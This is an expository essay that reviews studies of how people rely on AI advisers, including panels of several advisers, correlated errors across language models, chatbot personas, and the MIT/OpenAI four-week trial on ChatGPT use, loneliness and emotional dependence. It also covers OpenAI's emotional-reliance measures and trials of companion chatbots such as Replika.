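Each question had only two possible answers, so in every disagreement either the person or the panel was right. That ties the measures together:

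Accuracy in disagreements = *q* × RAIR + (1 − *q*) × RSR

Here *q* is the share of disagreements in which the panel was right. For Marta, this gives 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.25, or about 0.6. Researchers often publish everything in this equation except *q*, so a reader can solve for *q* to see how good the advice was when it mattered.

### What a majority is worth

People have good reason to give agreement some weight. If three independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, all three will be right 34.3 per cent of the time and exactly two will be right 44.1 per cent of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority will be right 78.4 per cent of the time. With five advisers, this rises to 83.7 per cent. If the advisers always gave the same answer as each other, the majority would still be right only 70 per cent of the time.

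When the advisers on a panel are equally accurate and independent, each dissenter cancels out one member of the majority, so only the majority's lead in votes counts as evidence for its answer.

| Split | Lead | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2–1 or 3–2 | 1 | 70% |
| 3–0 or 4–1 | 3 | 93% |
| 5–0 | 5 | 99% |

A three-to-two split is worth no more than the word of one adviser, even though the user has read five explanations.

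Real advisers fall between independent and identical. The published agreement scores imply that Tsuchiya and Baba's panels of three were unanimous on roughly 54 to 67 per cent of questions, depending on the task, whereas independent advisers with the same accuracy would be unanimous on only 37 per cent. One would expect this extra agreement from trees that learned from the same 500 profiles.

Language models share many of their errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

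Effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. The nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, three models would be worth 1.7 votes and five would be worth 2.0, so the fourth and fifth together add less than a third of a vote. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time when they all agreed.

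Some of the "errors" Kohli counted may be defensible, because he deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. If 55 people read a sentence one way and 45 read it another, and nine models choose the minority reading, he counts nine mistakes. The models' errors could be less correlated on questions with clearer answers, though later studies of law and mathematics also found that models shared many errors.

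### Three advisers helped a little, and five no more

In the income task, people with three advisers got 73.7 per cent of their final answers right, compared with 70.6 per cent for people with one (p = 0.012), a difference of about one and a half correct answers out of 50. In the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 per cent (p = 0.002), or two more correct answers. The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending.

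Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task, although the difference was close to significant on the dating task (p = 0.064). With about 30 people in each group, a difference of one or two correct answers is hard to detect, so this result doesn't show that five advisers were worse than three.

Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that five advisers brought no gain because near-even splits confused people. A simpler explanation is that the advisers share errors, so two more trees that mostly repeat the others add little information. Both could be true. Recording the accuracy of both each panel's majority and the people it advised would help separate the two explanations. If a majority of five is no more accurate than a majority of three, participants had nothing to gain from the two extra advisers.

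More advisers did not make people switch significantly more often either. In the income task, people switched in 54 per cent of disagreements with one adviser, 64 per cent with three and 60 per cent with five. In the dating task, the figures were 43, 45 and 40 per cent. Those participants arguably switched too little. Every adviser was right about 35 of the 50 profiles, so anyone who copied a single adviser throughout would have scored 70 per cent, two percentage points more than the typical participant with three advisers.

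### When the panel split

The degree of agreement changed people's behaviour much more than the number of advisers did. The next table gives the results for panels of five.

| Task | Split | Switched | Accepted correct advice (RAIR) | Kept own correct answer (RSR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5–0 | 88% | 99% | 20% |
| | 4–1 | 74% | 80% | 51% |
| | 3–2 | 30% | 31% | 68% |
| Reoffending | 5–0 | 67% | 68% | 58% |
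| | 4–1 | 38% | 35% | 50% |
| | 3–2 | 21% | 22% | 84% |
| Dating | 5–0 | 65% | 63% | 44% |
| | 4–1 | 42% | 43% | 62% |
| | 3–2 | 28% | 24% | 67% |

When all five AI advisers disagreed with participants about a person's income, participants almost always changed their answer if it was wrong, but they also changed it four times out of five when it was right.

When one of the five AIs dissented, people switched their answers significantly less often in the reoffending and dating tasks, but not in the income task. After advice from a four-to-one panel, people's answers were more accurate than their first answers in all three tasks. After a three-to-two split, their answers were not significantly more accurate in any task, and they barely distinguished good advice from bad. In the income task, they followed the majority 31 per cent of the time when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong.

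In panels of three, one dissenter had a larger effect on the income task. People kept 60 per cent of their correct answers when one adviser dissented, compared with 21 per cent when all three agreed. But they also accepted only 46 per cent of the correct advice, compared with 90 per cent when all three agreed. Dissent made people more likely to keep their own answers, whether right or wrong, and their accuracy in disagreements fell from 0.57 to 0.51.

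Participants' confidence roughly tracked the size of the majority's lead. It rose in every task after unanimous advice, fell in every task after a two-to-one split, and fell in two of the three tasks after a three-to-two split. It did not change significantly after a four-to-one split, where the majority led by three. People may sense that one dissenter among five matters less than one among three. The results also cast some doubt on the idea that three-to-two splits simply confused people, because a majority that leads by one deserves little more weight than a single adviser.

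Tsuchiya and Baba gave each participant a random set of trees but did not control whether the trees agreed, which depended on the profile. Panels were therefore unanimous more often on easy profiles, and people may have switched less after a split partly because profiles that split the panel tended to be harder. Asch avoided this problem by adding a dissenter while keeping the lines the same. A panel experiment could do the same by showing everyone the same profile and the same four predictions, with a fifth adviser that agrees for half of the participants and dissents for the rest.

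### Evidence or pressure?

A person who changes their mind because five advisers agree may be treating the agreement as evidence or giving in to pressure. Participants rated the pressure they felt from the advisers low, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Several described something closer to counting votes. One wrote, "When thinking in terms of majority voting, I decided to change my opinion." But another participant found repeated similar opinions "pressuring".

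Tsuchiya and Baba also checked whether people who reported more pressure, or who thought the AI more intelligent than themselves, switched more often. Three of the 18 correlations were significant, all from panels rather than single advisers. People who rated the AI as more intelligent switched more in the income task with five advisers and in the reoffending task with three. People who felt more pressure switched more in the reoffending task with five. About one of 18 tests would be significant by chance, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

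The researchers argue that people weren't just adding up votes, because accuracy didn't keep rising with the size of the panel. That doesn't follow if the trees share errors, since even someone who counted votes perfectly would gain little from advisers that make the same mistakes. Their broader conclusion, that agreement between AIs can work as evidence, is more convincing. Song and colleagues found little sign of this on social issues, but people can reasonably treat advice differently when a question has a correct answer.

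### Did people rely too much on unanimous panels?

The paper concludes that high consensus "fostered overreliance" and that this overreliance raised accuracy, because unanimous panels were usually right. A habit of following unanimous panels can raise people's accuracy, but the wrong answers it will sometimes lead them to accept can't contribute to that gain. Whether the habit is a mistake depends on how often the panel is right *when it disagrees with the person*.

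The equation for accuracy in disagreements gives a rough answer. In the income task with five unanimous advisers, that accuracy averaged 0.56:

0.56 = *q* × 0.99 + (1 − *q*) × 0.20

This makes *q* about 0.46. A similar calculation from the switch fraction gives 0.42. So when a unanimous panel contradicted someone about income, it was right slightly less than half the time.

That is possible even though unanimous panels were highly accurate, because people's first answers on those profiles were accurate too. Suppose a panel is unanimous on 20 profiles. The panel and the participant are both right about 16 of them, the panel alone is right about two, and the participant alone is right about two. The panel is right about 18 of the 20 profiles, but only two of the four on which it and the participant disagree. A user who has noticed the panel's overall record will expect too much of it when they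 disagree and she has to choose between the two answers.

In the income task, following unanimous advice had little net effect on accuracy, because people corrected nearly all their mistakes but also abandoned most of their correct answers.

For predictions of reoffending, by contrast, the main problem was under-reliance. The same calculations suggest that when a unanimous panel of five disagreed with a participant, the panel was right about nine times out of ten, yet people switched to its answer only two thirds of the time. They would have been more accurate if they had switched every time. Some participants resisted for reasons other than accuracy, and one wrote that they "couldn't let the AI take responsibility". That attitude is understandable when a prediction might keep someone in prison, but it can make predictions less accurate.

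All of these estimates are rough because they combine averages across participants, some of whom had few relevant cases. The RSR figures are especially rough. In the dating task with five unanimous advisers, the average RSR was 0.44 and the standard deviation was 0.53. Scores between 0 and 1 can spread that widely only if nine or fewer of the 32 participants had a score. In the income task, the spread implies that nearly everyone kept either all of their correct answers or none, probably because most people faced only one or two such cases. The figure of 20 per cent is best read as about one person in five keeping their correct answers.

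Research on single advisers also finds that people reject good advice. In *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 people solved logic problems with an AI that was right two thirds of the time. Those who overestimated their own score accepted correct advice in 27 per cent of the relevant cases, while those who judged it accurately did so in 58 per cent. *Knowing About Knowing* concludes that overconfidence leads to under-reliance, but it measured overconfidence by subtracting people's actual score from their estimate, and rejecting good advice lowers the actual score. Some people may therefore have counted as overconfident because they ignored the AI, rather than the reverse. Asking people for the estimate before they saw any advice, and comparing it with the score on their first answers, would avoid this problem.

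### Faces, names and a conversational tone

If social presence makes people follow advice, advisers that seem human should have more influence. In their second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three advisers photographs of faces, personal names and a conversational style, but generated the predictions with the same kind of trees as before. They compared the 88 new participants with those who had seen three plain advisers in the first study.

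| Switch fraction | Plain advisers | Human-like advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Reoffending | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Dating | 0.45 | 0.52 |

None of these differences was significant, nor were those in accuracy, RAIR or RSR. For income, a change of more than about 13 percentage points in either direction is unlikely given the data. For dating, the data are consistent with a rise of up to about 20 points, so human-like advisers could have a sizeable influence on more personal questions that this study did not detect.

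The presentation did change people's impressions. In a separate check with 61 people, ratings of whether the advisers seemed to have a personality rose from 1.39 to 4.07 out of 6, and ratings of emotion in their way of speaking rose from 1.71 to 3.20. But ratings did not change significantly on two questions closer to social presence, which asked whether the advice felt like help from a person and whether participants felt they were thinking together with someone. One participant complained that the assistant "didn't seem to cooperate" and just stated its view. The study is therefore good evidence that a face and a name are not enough to increase reliance by much. It is weaker evidence about agents that people experience as company, because participants may not have experienced these advisers that way.

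Answers to two survey questions differed between the plain and the human-like advisers. People with human-like advisers felt more in charge of their decisions in the income task and found the AI more helpful in the dating task. Thirty comparisons would produce one or two such differences by chance. Reactions varied, and one participant found an adviser called William "a bit pushy".

A Delft University of Technology study, *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026), varied an agent's manner in another setting and also recorded whether people checked what it told them. The 57 participants read a scripted chat about coffee and heart health. Half saw a friendly agent that used emojis and jokes, and half saw a scientific one that cited statistics and experts. Both agents gave the same information, including an error in one of the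 three replies. Each reply linked to two pages with correct information. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions, with a small bonus for each correct answer.

The researchers expected people to check the scientific agent less and agree with it more. Agreement, accuracy and trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two agents. Thirty-eight of the 57 participants opened no links. One participant who had not checked the links was satisfied partly because the agent "also pasted source links". Others said they use a chatbot to avoid visiting other pages.

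Degachi and colleagues report that the friendly agent led people to load the source pages more often, and they call persona design a promising way to encourage checking. The evidence is thin. Participants loaded source pages about 203 times, and just four people accounted for at least 84 of those loads. The analysis used Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the counts is about equal to their average once the model has accounted for known differences between people. Here the variance was 16 times the average before any such adjustment. The model also had 18 terms for 57 people. A few people in one group who clicked often could have produced the result. Persona alone did not significantly predict how many different links people opened.

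The null result for reliance is not very informative either. There were only three questions, so each person's agreement score could take only four values. Nobody answered before seeing the advice, so the researchers couldn't tell who had changed their mind. Some participants misread correct replies, and others reached the right answer by faulty reasoning from an incorrect reply. Tsuchiya and Baba's design is much better suited to measuring reliance because participants answer before and after each piece of advice.

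Degachi and colleagues describe trust in both agents as uniformly high, and call it over-trust given the error. Participants did rate the agents' competence at about 11.4 on a scale from 3 to 15. But their ratings on the questions about trust itself averaged 9.6 for the friendly agent and 9.9 for the scientific one, barely above the midpoint of 9. That isn't obviously too much trust in an agent that was wrong in one reply out of three. The participants' behaviour is more worrying than their ratings, because most people with lukewarm trust still didn't check the agents' replies.

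### From decision trees to agents in a chat

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants saw several AI advisers, each with a fluent explanation, and could immediately see which ones agreed. Users of a group chat see much the same, so the findings about how people react to unanimity and dissent probably apply to them too, although the value of the advisers' agreement transfers less well to group chats.

Each tree made its prediction without access to the others' answers, but agents in a chat can read one another's messages and often run on the same model. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding (2026) examined 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions and concluded that a model's agreement with itself indicates correctness only under some conditions. A model may repeat an answer because of a bias, a memorised shortcut or a preference for options in a certain position, and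 three agents running on that model under different names would repeat it too.

Using a different model for each agent helps less than one might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87 per cent of them picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but a user would have had no sure way of knowing which answer to believe.

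More capable models still tend to fail on the same questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. Chen had predicted 2.1 per cent, based on how often pairs of models fail together. He concludes that combining models helps when they fail on different questions, and that adding more models does little by itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models overlap more. As models improve, their unanimous answers will be right more often, but consulting a second or third model may add less to the first one's answer.

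Models can also agree on an interpretation that people reject. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified pupils' difficulties in mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human reference answers. Advice about a quarrel or a career depends at least as much on interpretation, so agents in a support chat could easily agree on a reading of the user's situation that her friends would dispute.

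If people respond to unanimous chat agents as they did to unanimous trees, over-reliance could be more common in a chat, because copies of one model will agree more often and their agreement will be weaker evidence that they are right. Conversation might reduce over-reliance, since a user can ask a dissenting agent for its reasons or tell the others something they overlooked, whereas the trees' advice was fixed. Or the agents might answer every objection so fluently that the user gives up sooner. An experiment could test this by using the same 50 profiles and letting half the participants question the advisers before they decide.

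The decisions also differ. Participants judged strangers from a few facts, were paid $5.50 for about 50 minutes' work and could not look anything up. Someone deciding whether to repair her own car knows more about the case, has more to lose and can phone a dealer. Higher stakes might make her check, though in the Delft study, where the correct information was one click away, most people did not look at it.

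## A four-week trial of ChatGPT use, trust and loneliness

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants spent less than an hour with their advisers. Some effects of spending time with AI, such as loneliness and dependence, may take weeks to appear, and most of the long studies concern a single chatbot. In one, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. The trial can't show what a second or third agent would add, but the researchers measured trust in the chatbot, attraction to it, dependence on it and loneliness in the same people, so they could see which of these were correlated.

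The latest version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the kind of chatbot people were given made no significant difference to how they fared, but that people who chose to use it more did worse. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, which is unlikely to have wanted the second result.

### Nine versions of a daily chat

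The researchers randomly assigned each person to type to ChatGPT, to talk with it in a neutral voice, or to talk with it in a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics (such as what they were grateful for), non-personal topics (such as history and technology), or anything they liked. The three modes and three types of conversation made nine conditions, with about 109 people in each.

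Participants were told to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, or about 11 per person per day. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a critique of the trial by Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, reports that participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day and that the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The average participant therefore spent about two and a half hours with ChatGPT over the four weeks.

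The trial had four main outcomes, which participants rated at the start and again after four weeks.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | People who used the chatbot more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 questions | 1–4 | Lonelier |
| Contact with other people | Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 questions | 0–5 | Less contact |
| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale, 9 questions | 1–5 | More dependent |
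| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, 11 questions | 1–5 | More problematic use |

The first two measure wellbeing. The Lubben scale measures how many relatives and friends a person hears from at least once a month, could confide in or could call on for help. It would detect the loss of a friend more readily than a slight drop in how often friends meet, so it may miss small changes within four weeks.

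The other two concern the chatbot. Emotional dependence means needing contact with it to feel all right and feeling distressed without it. Psychologists developed the scale for dependence on another person, and the researchers applied it to an AI. Problematic use covers signs people associate with addiction, such as being preoccupied with ChatGPT or finding it hard to cut down. A person can have one without the other; for example, a student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT may use it problematically but feel no affection for it.

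### Why the claims about voice disappeared

The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* came out in March 2025. Its abstract stated that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank among people who used them a lot, especially with the neutral voice. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint summary by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, similarly linked voice to better wellbeing with brief use and worse wellbeing with long daily use. The revised abstract no longer mentions a benefit from voice and states that the researchers detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

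The two abstracts sound contradictory, but both could describe the same data. The earlier claims came from an analysis that let the effect of voice depend on how long people used the chatbot. In simplified form:

Loneliness = *a* + *b* × voice + *c* × minutes + *d* × voice × minutes

"Voice" is 1 for people with a voice chatbot and 0 for people with text, so the gap in loneliness between the two groups is *b* + *d* × minutes and changes with use. If *b* were −0.10 and *d* were 0.02 (invented numbers), someone who hardly uses the chatbot would be about 0.10 points less lonely with voice than with text, and someone who uses it for ten minutes a day would be 0.10 points lonelier. At the actual average of 5.32 minutes, the gap would be less than 0.01. A researcher could truthfully report either that voice benefits brief users or that it has no overall effect.

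The overall comparison deserves more weight than comparisons at a given level of use. Random assignment made the voice and text groups similar at the start, but participants decided for themselves how long to chat. People who talk to a chatbot for ten minutes may differ from people who type for ten minutes, so comparing them can reintroduce differences that random assignment removed. This kind of analysis also tests many results, which makes false positives likely. Comparing each voice with text and each restricted type of conversation with the open one, and letting all four comparisons vary with use, gives eight results for each outcome and 32 across the four outcomes. One or two of those would be significant by chance.

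The trial found no effect of voice on loneliness, and any true difference between voice and text over four weeks of light use is likely to be small. Each mode had about 327 people, and starting loneliness strongly predicted final loneliness. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the trial would therefore probably have detected a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

The conditions did change the conversations. People in the text groups used more emotional language per message than people in the voice groups, and both users and ChatGPT expressed more emotion in personal conversations. An expressive voice gives stronger social cues than text, so the Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) theory predicts it should feel more like company. Even if it did, it didn't make people measurably less lonely after four weeks.

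### People who chatted more did worse

Participants who voluntarily used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, regardless of condition. The link with problematic use is the least surprising, because a scale that includes items on trouble cutting down partly measures how much people use something. The link with loneliness is more interesting but has several possible explanations.

Suppose Pavel talks to ChatGPT for 20 minutes every evening and is lonelier at the end of the month. The chats may have replaced phone calls to his sister, or he may have chatted more because he was already lonely. He may also have lost his job in the second week, which gave him more time to chat and fewer colleagues to see. Chatting and loneliness can also reinforce each other, if he skips a call to chat and missing the call makes the chatbot more attractive the next evening. In the 12-month panel study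 *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the direction the evidence favoured depended on how the researchers measured loneliness.

The trial's researchers tried to rule out the second explanation by taking people's starting scores into account. For loneliness, leaving out the other terms, their model was:

Final loneliness = *a* + 0.877 × starting loneliness + *c* × daily use

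Ophir and colleagues object that this analysis can't separate the chatbot's effects from existing distress. Their example is Jonny, whose loneliness score falls from 32, the highest possible, to 22. He is still lonelier than most people, so they argue that the model would link his heavy use to loneliness without accounting for his improvement.

The example doesn't work, because the model in effect compares Jonny with people who started equally lonely. If someone who starts at 16 typically ends at 16, someone who starts 16 points higher, at 32, should end about 0.877 × 16, or 14, points higher, at 30. Jonny ends 8 points below that, so his heavy use would count as evidence that chatting *reduces* loneliness. Ophir and colleagues would rather model the change from start to finish, but subtracting the starting score from both sides of the equation doesn't change *c* as long as the model still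 includes that score.

They are right that the adjustment may be incomplete, but for a different reason. Questionnaires measure loneliness with some error, so a model that adjusts for the measured starting score corrects too little for real differences in starting loneliness. If heavy users were actually 3 points lonelier than light users throughout the month, and measurement error were the only reason the coefficient is 0.877 rather than 1, the adjustment would remove about 2.6 of those points. The remaining 0.4 would look like harm from the chatbot, even though nobody's loneliness had changed.

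Comparing raw changes, without the starting score in the model, would correctly give zero in that case. But it can also wrongly make the chatbot look helpful, because someone who happens to feel dreadful on the first day may chat a lot and feel better a month later anyway. Neither method accounts for Pavel losing his job, which happened after the first questionnaire.

The published effects are also small. Ophir and colleagues report that the strongest result for how conditions changed the link with use had a coefficient of 0.05, which they treat as roughly equal to a correlation of 0.05. A correlation of that size accounts for 0.25 per cent of the variation between people. Heavy use could still have affected a few people badly without this showing in the average.

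Metz (2025), in *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, reports that Cathy Mengying Fang, the paper's first author, didn't want people to conclude that more use necessarily does harm, because the trial did not vary the amount of use. A new trial could do so by asking half the participants to use ChatGPT for five minutes a day and the other half for thirty. Many would ignore the request, but comparing the two groups as assigned would still show whether asking people to use ChatGPT more makes them lonelier.

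### Trust and attraction went with dependence

People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more social attraction to it (seeing it as a friend who could fit into their personal lives), also reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. People with a stronger tendency to become attached in relationships were also more likely to report bad outcomes.

The trial can't show whether people first come to trust a chatbot, then grow fond of it and then find that they need it. According to the first version of the paper, participants rated trust and attraction at the end of the four weeks, at about the same time as their final dependence. Someone who has come to need the chatbot every night may describe it as trustworthy and likeable for that reason. Pavel's ratings on the first day, before he had any habit to justify, would be better evidence of whether trust comes first.

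In Hu and colleagues' experiment, adding a second agent made people feel more connected to the agents but did not clearly increase their trust. If feeling connected is enough to make people dependent, a group chat could increase dependence even when people trust it no more than a single chatbot. Fang and colleagues' result is compatible with this, but testing it would require comparing people who use one agent with people who use two over several weeks, with the same dependence questionnaire for both groups.

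Emotional dependence is different from reliance. Someone might feel uneasy on an evening without ChatGPT and still ignore its advice about their savings. The trial measured four outcomes, but did not measure whether people followed the chatbot's advice or whether the advice was good.

### What a group without a chatbot adds

On average, participants were slightly less lonely after the trial than before it. Ophir and colleagues think this should be the study's main message, since people have long found relief in expressing feelings and being heard. But every participant had a chatbot, and without a similar group that had none, the trial can't show how much loneliness would have fallen anyway. People may have joined during a bad month that was going to end regardless, or they may have liked being part of a study and having something to do each day.

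Ophir and colleagues consider a waiting list an inadequate control because it couldn't separate the benefit of talking about personal matters from the effect of using any chatbot. They would use the group with non-personal topics as the baseline, rather than the group that could discuss anything. That suits a study of how chatbot therapy works, but someone deciding whether to start talking to ChatGPT needs a comparison with people who don't.

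The much larger French experiment in which people enjoyed talking to a chatbot but became lonelier comes close to making that comparison. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Compared with the others, the people who had the conversations also grew less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants and that those who had the AI conversations spent less time with friends and family in person.

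This weakens one of the arguments by Ophir and colleagues. They found it implausible that a few minutes a day could make anyone lonelier and thought it more likely that distressed people had sought out the chatbot. In the French trial, the participants asked to have daily conversations were chosen at random, so earlier distress can't explain the difference between the groups. One conversation a day also isn't extreme use.

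The MIT and OpenAI trial found no significant difference between personal and other conversations, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the French result. All of the trial's participants chatted with an AI, so any harm that chatting does regardless of topic would have affected every group. The French effect may also have been too small for the earlier trial to detect. An experiment with about 6,000 people in each group can detect a difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is too small to notice in a friend.

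The French experiment doesn't show whether the AI itself made things worse. Its participants had to bring up something personal every day, and Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that such conversations might sometimes prolong rumination or reinforce grievances. Writing in a diary might do the same, so a third group that wrote about personal matters for the same amount of time would show whether the AI's replies were the cause.

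### How people use ChatGPT when nobody assigns them a topic

People in a trial use a chatbot partly because they have agreed to, so Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They analysed more than 3 million real conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. The joint summary reports nearly 40 million interactions, probably counting individual messages. Automated classifiers labelled the conversations and recorded only the labels, so no researcher saw what users had written.

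The classifiers checked conversations for affective cues, which are signs of empathy, affection or support from the user or ChatGPT. The vast majority of conversations contained none, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most affective cues.

The researchers also examined heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with it aloud. Heavy users were those who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day of the study. Even in this group, emotional exchanges made up a large share of use for only a few people. Those few were more likely to agree that they considered ChatGPT a friend.

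That concentration makes averages misleading. If one person in a hundred became lonelier by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, average loneliness would rise by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. A trial of 981 people is far too small to detect that rise, even though about ten of them would be seriously harmed. A study that recruited people who already call ChatGPT a friend would be more likely to show what happens to them.

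The classifiers make mistakes and can miss nuance. For example, they may label a sarcastic "thanks, you're a real friend" as affection. Heavy emotional use is also not bad in itself, and the analysis doesn't show whether ChatGPT replaced other people in these users' lives or provided company when nobody else was available.

### How OpenAI measures emotional reliance

OpenAI uses the term "emotional reliance" for something close to emotional dependence. It estimates how many users show signs of it and tests how its models respond to those signs.

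In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT", according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users then, so this amounts to at least 1.2 million people. Such signs appeared in 0.03 per cent of messages, a figure the technology news site DIGIT also reported. *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* explains that OpenAI was looking for people who seemed to rely on ChatGPT so heavily that their relationships, wellbeing or duties suffered. Merely enjoying a chat or thanking ChatGPT warmly shouldn't count.

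At that rate, a random group of 981 users would include one or two such people in a given week. The trial's findings on dependence are therefore mostly about differences among people OpenAI would not have counted in that category.

The estimate of 0.15 per cent is uncertain because it is hard to count something so rare. If the true rate were 0.05 per cent and the detection method wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, the result would still be about 0.15 per cent, and two thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms. The method is also likely to miss some people, since someone can need ChatGPT badly without writing anything that shows it, or neglect friends without mentioning them. The trial's questionnaire could have identified such people if they answered honestly.

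OpenAI tests a model by giving it difficult conversations and using other language models to grade its replies. According to OpenAI's document on sensitive conversations, the main score, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies in which the graders find nothing that the company's policy forbids. If the graders passed 90 of 100 replies, the model would score 0.90. In the emotional reliance test, the forbidden material is anything related to unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it.

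OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reports that an October 3, 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, produced 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. The range covers several kinds of sensitive conversation, including emotional reliance. OpenAI then added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests, starting with GPT-5.1. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that, according to OpenAI, the next model, GPT-5.2, scored higher on these tests than earlier models.

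These scores measure ChatGPT's replies, not their effect on users. If a user writes that he no longer needs his friends because he has ChatGPT, a reply that encourages him to call one of them should pass even if he doesn't. Better replies may well reduce dependence, but a kinder and more sensible chatbot could also be harder to give up. OpenAI could test this by giving its next such update to a random half of its users first, then asking people in both halves a month later how lonely they are and how they feel on days without ChatGPT.

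## Companion chatbots and loneliness over weeks and a year

Companion chatbots are designed to offer friendship, unlike ChatGPT, a general assistant that some people come to treat as a friend. Replika gives each user a virtual friend, mentor or romantic partner, and Character.AI offers a choice of invented characters. If attachment to a chatbot changes people's social lives, the change should appear among users of these products. Researchers have studied these users in trials lasting several weeks and by following them for a year.

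### Filling a gap or displacing people

There are two accounts of how a companion chatbot affects someone's social life. In the compensation account, people who lack company turn to a chatbot, which provides some of it. In the displacement account, users spend time with the chatbot and confide in it when they would otherwise have turned to other people, so they see less of those people and become lonelier.

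For a widow who chats with Replika every evening, the chatbot may be filling a gap if she would otherwise have watched television, but it is displacing human contact if she would otherwise have phoned her daughter. Both can happen to the same person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* proposes that a chatbot's reassurance may ease students' loneliness, but that getting used to such undemanding support may make them more anxious with real people.

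If lonely people use companion chatbots more than others do, that would fit either the compensation or the displacement account. Compensation also requires that the chatbot makes them less lonely, and displacement requires that they spend less time with other people or enjoy their company less.

### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. The games are a good comparison because they also involve typing alone in an app that offers small rewards and advertises a subscription. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots to prove they had taken part, and 155 finished.

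The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in how they rated their friendships and family relationships, or in how they thought the activity had affected their social lives. The average result therefore supports neither account. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so a large effect is unlikely but a modest one is still possible.

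Guingrich and Graziano argue that the averages hide a process that depends on how human the chatbot seems. Participants rated how lifelike Replika was and how much they thought it had feelings, consciousness and a will of its own. Each extra point of wanting company at the start was associated with a human-likeness rating 0.54 points higher, and each extra point of human-likeness with a "social impact" score 0.30 points higher. The indirect association between wanting company and social impact, through human-likeness, is therefore 0.54 × 0.30, or 0.16, a little over half of the total association of 0.29.

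"Social impact" here measures the size of the reported effect, regardless of whether it was helpful or harmful. Participants rated the activity's effect on their social interactions and relationships from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), and the researchers counted the distance from the neutral 4, so answers of 2 and 6 both score 2. In the abstract, the researchers call the finding a possible cause for concern. But when they took direction into account, people who saw Replika as more human reported more helpful effects. These people's scores on a separate questionnaire about social health were no better or worse than other people's.

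The word-game players are another reason for caution, because some of them also attributed human qualities to the games. Each extra point on that measure went with 0.31 more points of social impact, almost the same as for Replika. The more likely explanation is that some people give higher ratings to unusual statements of every kind, since Wordle is unlikely to have changed anyone's friendships by seeming conscious. Replika did differ from the games at the earlier step, where wanting company predicted seeing the chatbot as human but did not predict seeing the games that way. Loneliness at the start predicted neither.

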